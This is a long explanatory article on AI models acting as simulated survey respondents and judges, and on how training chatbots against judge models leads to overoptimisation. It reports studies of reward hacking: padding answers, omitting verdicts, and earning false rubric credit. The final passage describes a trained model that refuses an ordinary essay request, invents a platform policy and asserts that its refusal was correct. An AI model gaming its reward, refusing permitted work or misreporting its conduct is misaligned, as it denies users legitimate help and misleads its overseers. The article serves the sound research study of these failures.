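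People who often disagreed with others were harder to simulate, as were people who often chose "neutral" on helpfulness. Simulated raters will therefore be least reliable when a developer uses them to find out what dissenters think. The annotators never judged the same items twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error came from their own inconsistency.

### Digital twins

Digital twins take the same idea much further. Each is a model given a long record of one real person's answers and asked to respond as that person would. Early results were encouraging. Twins built from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people matched those people's answers on the General Social Survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Twins built from over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions reached 88% by the same measure on a different set of questions.

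*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of the second set of twins. The team, mostly at Columbia University, ran 19 preregistered studies, many with new material, and compared the twins with the people they were based on. The comparison covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

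| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only 12 points above the 63% that random answers score. Twins given a person's full record were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts (the difference was 0.002). The full record did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

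Two sets of simulated ratings can have the same average error but differ in how well they correlate with the real ratings. Suppose two drivers of the same age and background rate draft B at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might give both of them a 3, while their twins might give 3 and 5. The average error is one point either way, but only the twins put the drivers in the right order. That would help identify which drivers like draft B most, although a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

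The correlation was lower when people had to evaluate something as good or bad. When twins rated the creativity of ideas, they rated some lower because they came from humans. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The main results used GPT-4.1, but none of the newer models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall.

### Flattening and exaggeration

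Personas go wrong in two ways. Flattening makes people seem more alike than they are, and exaggeration makes groups seem more different than they are. In October 2026, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* reported flattening in AI-generated respondents, which led to the same conclusion as a survey of 604 people but gave far fewer distinct answers. Chen and colleagues found exaggeration, with gaps between groups two to four times as large as the real ones.

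Both can come from the same habit. Suppose a model always gives the most common answer for whichever group it is playing, and the developer asks it about two pairs of drafts:

| | Under-40s choosing B | Over-60s choosing B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, real patients | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| First pair, personas | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Second pair, real patients | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
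| Second pair, personas | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The personas show none of the variation within each age group on either pair. This exaggerates the gap between the groups on the first pair, where their majorities disagree, and erases it on the second, where their majorities agree.

Real models are less extreme, but several results fit this pattern. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the Korean study, two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical pairs of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. The Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and also made some opinions look nearly universal.

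Chen and colleagues measured exaggeration in a second way, by asking how much of the variation in answers group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Part of a difference like this can come from flattening, because the share explained (η²) rises whenever the variation within groups shrinks, even if every group's average is right. In the first pair of drafts above, for example, age explains 4% of the variation among real patients and 100% among the personas. The separate finding that the gaps between groups were too large is therefore the clearer evidence of exaggeration.

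A fixed habit of giving the usual answer can be at most part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues still found exaggeration when the models gave a probability for each option, which allows for variation within a group. The habit also wouldn't explain why the Korean personas so often showed a difference in the wrong direction. In those cases, the model seems to be wrong about what the group thinks.

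These errors matter most when a developer wants to know which group to design for. Chen and colleagues checked whether the models could identify the group that held an attitude most strongly. The models picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and in most of the international ones. In up to 41% of the international cases, they produced a large split between groups that hardly differed in reality. Larger models exaggerated differences at least as much as the smallest one, and often more. Averaging over many personas would not remove an error they all share.

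Tests on well-known questions can also make personas look better than they are. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* cites a 2025 study in which synthetic answers came within about four points of the human result on one frequently polled question, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Peng and colleagues found a similar gap with the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. Twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included the classic version. A judge model nearly always works with new material, because it compares answers that a chatbot has only just written.

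## Does a panel of many personas cancel out the errors?

A developer who doubts the score from one simulated patient, such as a bus driver, can simulate a hundred patients and average their scores, in the hope that their mistakes will offset one another. The more the personas make the same mistakes, the less averaging will cancel them out.

Take the gap between a persona's score for an answer and the score that a real person of that description would give, and split it into two parts, b + e. The first part, b, is a bias that every persona has on every answer, such as too much liking for long replies. The second part, e, varies from persona to persona and from answer to answer. If e has variance s², and r is the average correlation between two personas' values of e, then averaging n personas leaves a variance of

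s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

When r is zero, this is s²/n, so a hundred personas have a hundredth of the variance of one. When r is above zero, the panel is only as precise as some smaller number of independent judges. That number is the effective panel size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, a hundred personas count as 100/50.5, or about two independent judges. With r = 0.1, they count as 100/10.9, or about nine. Adding more personas hardly helps, because a panel can never count as more than 1/r independent judges.

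| Personas | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Averaging doesn't reduce the bias b, which is why b doesn't appear in the formula. If every persona rates draft B one point too high on a seven-point scale, and e has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single persona is typically off by 1.8 points. The average of a hundred personas with r = 0.1 is typically off by 1.1 points, and the average of a million fully independent ones would still be off by 1.

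A developer has to calculate r from the personas' errors, not just from how often they agree. Two accurate judges agree most of the time because both are right, and personas can also disagree for good reasons, since a pharmacist and a bus driver want different things from an answer.

### Personas on the same model

A hundred personas usually run on one model. If that model lacks the information that water tablets make ibuprofen riskier for someone on lisinopril, all hundred personas will lack it, including the simulated pharmacist. Research on personas mostly measures how similar their answers are, which is only indirect evidence about r.

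Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas on 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. A persona's view on one subject predicted its views on others much better than a real person's did. A single underlying pattern accounted for too much of the variation in the personas' answers, and weaker patterns found in the human data were missing. Controlling for the demographic facts in the prompt removed much of the correlation between the personas' opinions, far more than it did for people, which suggests the models were inferring a whole set of opinions from a few facts. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that evaluators should count it as a failure when synthetic data has a cleaner structure than human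 data.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 personas from individual respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared their answers to 15 questions with the respondents' own. On a measure of how many separate patterns the answers contained, with a maximum of 15, people scored 9.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.0 and GPT-5-mini 5.3. The facts in the persona explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's.

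Asking the same persona again did little to restore the missing variety. The variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona's facts left unexplained, so a developer who runs each persona ten times will mostly get similar answers. Suchecki and Florès also describe a shift in the level of all the answers, and this shift differed between the two models. In a panel run on one model, the shift works like b, so adding personas won't remove it.

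### Different models, similar mistakes

Even a panel spread over several models can share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A panel made up of each company's best model may therefore be less independent than it seems.

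Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a judge model does. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that level, a panel of any size would be worth no more than about one and a half independent judges. But the correlation is probably too high, because the researchers measured errors against a single set of human ratings, and any mistake in those ratings shows up as the same error in both models.

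*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges.

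Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. He also estimated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the same judges had erred independently.

| Dataset | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
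| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge slightly understates the panel's value, since a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best. On MNLI, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, and voting improved on that by 4.5 points. If the judges' errors had been independent, the gain would have been 26 points.

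All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, but their unanimous verdicts were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. For panels that check facts, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes finding the kinds of error that the whole panel tends to miss and checking approvals at risk of those errors against evidence.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. That can't explain all of them, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed. People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that human panels would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same data, though this estimate is based on ten labels drawn at random for each item, not on the same ten people throughout.

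Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and having the judges reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors were all cross-company pairs, and Claude and Gemini were the most alike. Kohli didn't test personas, but says they could in principle change the correlation. To do that, a persona would have to change which faults a model notices, and not only its tone of voice.

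*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests this explanation. For juries of repeated votes from one model, predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the jury's actual accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlated errors missed by less than one.

### Do similar answers mean similar judgements?

Models also write alike, which people often cite as evidence that they think alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The average embedding similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river.

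That similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how alike people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study had no such comparison. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the study's threshold for convergence, simply because they answered the same request. The original study's pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors in their own test. But asking for more variety reliably increased it, which suggests that part of the sameness is a default that prompting can change.

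Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from judge models and reward models. The scores matched the human averages less closely on answers that people disagreed about. Part of this drop is expected, because such answers tend to have middling averages, which leaves less variation to predict. Still, developers usually assemble a varied panel because people are likely to disagree, and the panel's members seem to be least reliable in those cases.

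### When the judge prefers its own kind

Shared errors can also inflate the scores of particular chatbots. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers counted as right when they matched errors in the key. A judge model can therefore favour related models without recognising their style.

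A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to measure because that family's answers may be better. The solution is to show the same answers to judges from other families. If a Llama judge picks Llama's answers 60% of the time and the other judges pick them 54% of the time, the Llama judge's preference is six percentage points.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues made this comparison in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), using 9,312 judgements by four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. All four preferred their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A commonly used measure without the correction tracked the quality of each family's answers almost perfectly (r = 0.95), so earlier reports of self-preference may partly reflect how good the models were. The corrected preference was closely related to how predictable the judge found the text. Controlling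 for predictability reduced the preference by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

These are older models, and their verdicts reversed on 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The size of the preference may well differ in current models. But a hundred personas run on one model all share that model's preference, so if the chatbot under test comes from the same family, the panel will tend to favour it.

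Using several model families on a panel reduces the effect of any one family's bias toward its own chatbots. If one of four equally represented families favors its own chatbots by six points, their win rate rises by only about 1.5 points. If all four favor their own equally, the biases cancel out when their chatbots compete with each other, but a chatbot from a fifth family is still at a disadvantage because no model on the panel favors it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the families on the panel changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons.

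### What panels are good for

Panels and repeated comparisons remove random error. One sign of random error is a preference cycle, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judge models compare every pair among four answers and found cycles in 5% to 9% of cases, with GPT-5.2 at the low end.

Their method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts and discards the verdicts that don't fit. Suppose a judge compares four drafts and prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, C to D, and D to A. Counting wins leaves A tied with B, and C tied with D. But the order A, B, C, D contradicts only the preference for D over A. Discarding that verdict breaks the ties, because wins minus losses are then 2, 1, −1 and −2.

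The researchers used these scores to train two small models, which did slightly better on most benchmarks than models trained with other ways of combining the verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the larger model scored 52.9, compared with 52.0 for the next best method. That difference is within the margin of error, and judge models graded the answers.

Cycles don't expose systematic error. A judge that always picks the longer draft never contradicts itself, so the method would leave its verdicts unchanged. A panel can also produce a cycle without any error. Suppose the bus driver ranks three drafts A, B, C, the pharmacist ranks them B, C, A, and the daughter ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three personas prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so removing the cycle would hide a real disagreement.

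Panels can also bring in considerations that a single judge overlooks. *Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes MAJ-Eval, a system that reads research papers about a task, picks out the groups of people concerned and what each cares about, and writes personas to match. Each persona first scores the output alone. The personas in a group then debate and may revise their scores, and the system averages the results across groups.

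The researchers tested MAJ-Eval on 70 questions and answers written for children's stories and 102 summaries of medical studies, all of which human experts had rated. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MAJ-Eval's correlation with the experts' overall ratings was 0.47 on the stories and 0.39 on the summaries, compared with 0.31 and 0.34 for a single judge using the same model. Its largest gain over the single judge was in rating whether the story questions suited young children (0.40 against 0.20), but it did worse in rating their grammar (0.14 against 0.20). With so few items, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

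The personas' instructions seem to have helped a good deal. Replacing them with one-line roles such as "preschool teacher" lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.43 on the stories and from 0.40 to 0.30 on the summaries. Debate brought 15 of the 20 groups closer to the experts. It also increased agreement among Claude's personas in every group, so their agreement after a debate isn't independent confirmation.

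Combining the groups added little. On the stories, the simulated teachers alone matched the full panel's correlation of 0.47, and on the summaries, the simulated emergency doctors alone reached 0.40, slightly above the full panel. Similar errors across the groups would explain this. Experts also provided the human judgements used for comparison throughout, so we can't tell from this test whether the simulated children and parents judged as real ones would.

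A developer can also learn how much weight to give each judge. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges score 2,000 answers, each for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a small neural network to combine the scores. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in the target ratings, compared with 49.8% for the plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge. A simple linear correction of the scores reached 54.4%, so much of the gain over the plain average came from adjusting the scale.

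Despite the paper's title, the target ratings came from a model playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The experiment shows that ten judges can jointly predict a simulated panel's ratings, which is a much weaker result than predicting people's. It also illustrates how differently random and systematic errors behave. When the researchers added random noise to 30% of the training ratings, the system still explained over half the variation. When they distorted half the ratings systematically, for instance by squeezing them towards the middle of the scale, it explained less than 40%.

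Weighting helped much less in Kohli's study. Even when he used the correct answers to set the weights, the reliable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. This is probably because his nine judges all answered the same question, while the ten judges in the other study each looked for something different. A panel is more likely to be worth using if each member checks something different, such as the dose, the warning signs or the reading level.

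### What a narrow confidence interval means

If 60 of 100 personas prefer draft B, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. With 10,000 personas and the same split, the interval narrows to 59% to 61%. The formula treats the personas as independent draws from the population of interest, but they come from a simulation. The interval shows roughly where the result would fall if the developer generated more personas in the same way. It doesn't reveal an error that all the personas share, because such an error shifts their answers together and can't be detected from the spread.

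*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations run for twelve industry partners and states that its intervals don't measure the gap between simulated and real users.

One of their studies simulated 900 people in India to find out what keeps patients from getting care. All 212 personas with a full set of answers about taking medicine were classified as not taking it as prescribed. The researchers treat this result as a reason to examine the questionnaire and the simulation. In a survey of independent patients, the same result would put the true rate of not taking medicine as prescribed above 98%.

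In another of their studies, a business wanted to know whether clients would accept a revised contract letter. The researchers showed the old and new versions to the same 400 personas on two models and got two narrow intervals that were far apart.

| Model | Accepted old letter | Accepted new letter | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.25% | 28.75% | 28.5 points (24.1 to 32.9) |
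| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 20.75% | 9.25 points (6.4 to 12.1) |

Both models favoured the new letter, which is some reason to try it on real clients. But their estimates differ by 19 points, so at least one must be wrong by more than nine points, over twice the margin of error reported for either. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between the models wouldn't have shown that the estimates were accurate, because only matched data from real people can show how much a simulation differs from them.

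## What happens when a model is trained to please the proxy?

A developer usually checks a judge model on the ordinary answers a chatbot already writes. If the judge overrates a rare kind of answer, the check will probably miss the fault. But training favours whichever answers score highest, however rare they were in the check, so the chatbot will probably learn to write more of the overrated kind.

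*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a chatbot has only three possible answers to a question, A, B and C. An answer's true quality is the chance that it is acceptable. The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Answer C has a lot of this feature.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
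|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If the developer tests this judge on random pairs of different answers, the judge will pick the better answer 92% of the time, because nearly all the pairs compare A with B. That would be an excellent score for a judge model.

Now the developer uses the judge to improve the chatbot by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. C is kept whenever it is drawn, and a larger n makes drawing it more likely.

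| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of ending up with C | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The first few draws help because they nearly always replace B with A. Once B is gone, more draws only make C more likely. At n = 64 the answers are much worse than with no selection, although the proxy score has risen at every step. This is overoptimisation, and true quality falls towards 0.4 as n keeps growing.

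*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the same idea in general form:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Overoptimisation happens when training raises the score through the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. This can only happen if the bias differs between answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts the judge's curve by a constant, so it can't make quality fall while the score rises.

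### How far can training safely go?

Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible answer y, it takes the log of the new probability π(y) divided by the old one π₀(y), and averages these logs using the new probabilities:

KL = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

An unchanged policy has a KL of zero. If Gans's chatbot learned to give only answer A, its KL would be ln(1/0.49), or 0.71. If it learned to give only C, its KL would be ln(1/0.02), or 3.91, because C was rare before training. For best-of-n with long answers that rarely repeat, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64.

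In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure to plot overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had a fixed "gold" reward model label pairs of answers, trained other reward models on the labels, and optimised against those. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that the gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

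reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Since the gold judge was a model, these curves describe how one model's scores diverge from another's. If the gold judge shared a fault with the models trained on its labels, that fault would appear as quality in the curves.

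Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(K, ln M))

The reasoning treats training as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of N draws lies at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the data limit how many draws the policy has information about, and the KL limits how selectively it can choose among them. Beyond a KL of about ln M, optimisation has no more information to use and starts to exploit errors.

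The test of the data half of this rule used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while the square root of M explained 80.3%. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. Either way, more data helps little. By the square-root formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak gain by only about 40%. This experiment also had no human raters, and it selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one.

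The standard remedy is a KL penalty. Training maximises the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, so a larger λ keeps the policy closer to where it started. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In Gans's example, λ = 0.05 gives an average true quality of 0.857, which is better than best-of-n achieves at any n, but lowering λ to 0.005 reduces it to 0.555. The best λ depends on how wrong the proxy is about rare answers, which the developer doesn't know.

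### A simulator that needed human inconsistency

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of these ideas with real people in *AlpacaFarm*. They built simulated annotators that cost about 45 times less than crowdworkers, so that researchers could try out training methods without paying for human labels.

Their simplest annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time, so by the usual check it was as good as a person. But GPT-4 was far more consistent. On a measure of how often a single verdict departs from the majority of several, it scored 0.10 and people scored 0.35. The researchers therefore built a second simulator, a pool of 13 annotators that varied in model, prompt and the examples in the prompt, and flipped 25% of its labels at random.

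They then trained models on human labels and on labels from each simulator, with increasingly strong optimisation. With human labels, people liked the outputs more up to a point and then less. The varied simulator reproduced this rise and fall. The single GPT-4 prompt showed no fall, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors to exploit. Randomly flipping labels seemed enough on its own to cause overoptimisation, though the effect was strongest when flipping was combined with the 13 annotators. The single-prompt result has another weakness. GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so learning any of GPT-4's biases would have counted as an improvement.

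For comparing training methods, the varied simulator worked very well. Its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human labels and human evaluation, or 0.94 without the systems that the researchers hadn't trained. As a source of training data it was useless. Crowdworkers compared the trained models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time:

| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Win rate according to people |
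|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Varied simulator | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human | 55% |

So human labels had an advantage of about five points over GPT-4's. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human labels on summaries and helpful dialogue in the same year, so the advantage probably depends on the task and the judge. Answer length may also explain some of it. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers, and selecting the best of 16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 characters to 570. The models were small even for the time, and only 16 crowdworkers provided the human judgements.

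### How a judge's taste becomes the policy's habit

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why training so often amplifies features like length and flattery. A single score can't capture everything people care about, so the judge relies on features that usually accompany quality. Adding more of those features is easier for the policy than giving a better answer.

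A judge model can also favour shorter text. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a 0.6B model's Chinese essays sound less like AI. A judge model compared pairs of the model's essays, and Qian trained the model on the verdicts with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. The target length in the prompts was about 300 characters. The median essay was 237 characters long before training and 75 after training on 240 pairs.

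The judge had picked the shorter essay in 68% of its consistent verdicts. Training amplified this moderate preference, shortening the model's essays by more than two thirds. Using only pairs whose lengths were within 30 characters of each other didn't prevent this, because the chatty style that the judge liked also tends to be brief. A length check that Qian had set in advance detected the drop before anyone evaluated the essays.

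Qian's fix was to add a term to the training objective that rewards the model for keeping the preferred essays themselves likely. With a small weight on this term, essays became longer again and kept most of the new style. The paper gives their median length as 156 characters in one place and 213 in another. The judge still preferred these essays to the original model's in 77% of comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with 83% for an earlier run on 89 pairs. A larger weight made the new style fade. The evaluation covered only eight prompts, and Qian couldn't confirm that people share the judge's preferences.

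*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used questions with known answers, which made the damage easier to measure. The researchers trained an 8B model on legal reasoning tasks with a proxy that counted case citations, legal jargon and words. This fixed formula was much cruder than a judge model, but a poor judge model might reward the same features. During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%.

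Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers. Each response had to end with a line giving the model's verdict, and the share that did so properly dropped from 90% to 11%. The proxy rewarded longer responses than the 256-token limit allowed, so the model ran out of room before the last line. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, which suggests it hadn't simply become worse at law, though that figure rests on only about 35 answers.

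This run used a KL penalty throughout, but it didn't prevent the collapse. Sahoo and Shenk argue that leaving out the answer is the best strategy under any proxy of this kind that doesn't penalise the omission, so they recommend rewarding correctness or at least a properly formatted answer. That would fix this fault, but not faults that nobody has thought to account for in the reward.

### Rubrics and early stopping

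Rubrics seem harder to exploit because the judge has to check specific points instead of giving an overall impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7B model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

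At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, most of the progress the weak judge recorded was false. It gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required claim, or merely stayed on topic. If a rubric required the ibuprofen answer to name water tablets and explain why they add to the risk, the weak judge might accept a passing mention of "other medicines". The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

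Early stopping is the obvious remedy, but the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. When the gap stops shrinking, further training is probably teaching the policy to exploit the judge. In all four runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100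 steps of when they did.

Using a stronger judge or stopping training at the right time does not correct a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. The trained model's completeness had risen by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but its factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and its conciseness by 2.9.

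The researchers' likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. A chatbot trained this way would list every warning sign and every risky medicine for our bus driver, along with a few false ones. Panel members had agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but only models compared the finished answers as a whole.

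A model can also earn credit by asserting that its answers are correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded answers and had to quote supporting text for each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the training target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the faulty rubric in place, and repairs it before training.

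### When agreement doesn't predict the outcome

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that choosing the judge with the highest agreement score can fail to prevent these problems. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained policies to score well with the smaller judges. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and others gave the score immediately.

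| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge (alpha) | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on final scores only | 0.851 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement in this table failed, and a much smaller one with lower agreement seemed to succeed. In every case, the training judge ended up giving the policy almost full marks. Larger judges without reasoning allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

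The researchers found that the apparently successful policy, a Llama 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a platform policy. It then wrote a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, added a note saying that the refusal was correct, and made up a policy forbidding this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this pattern.

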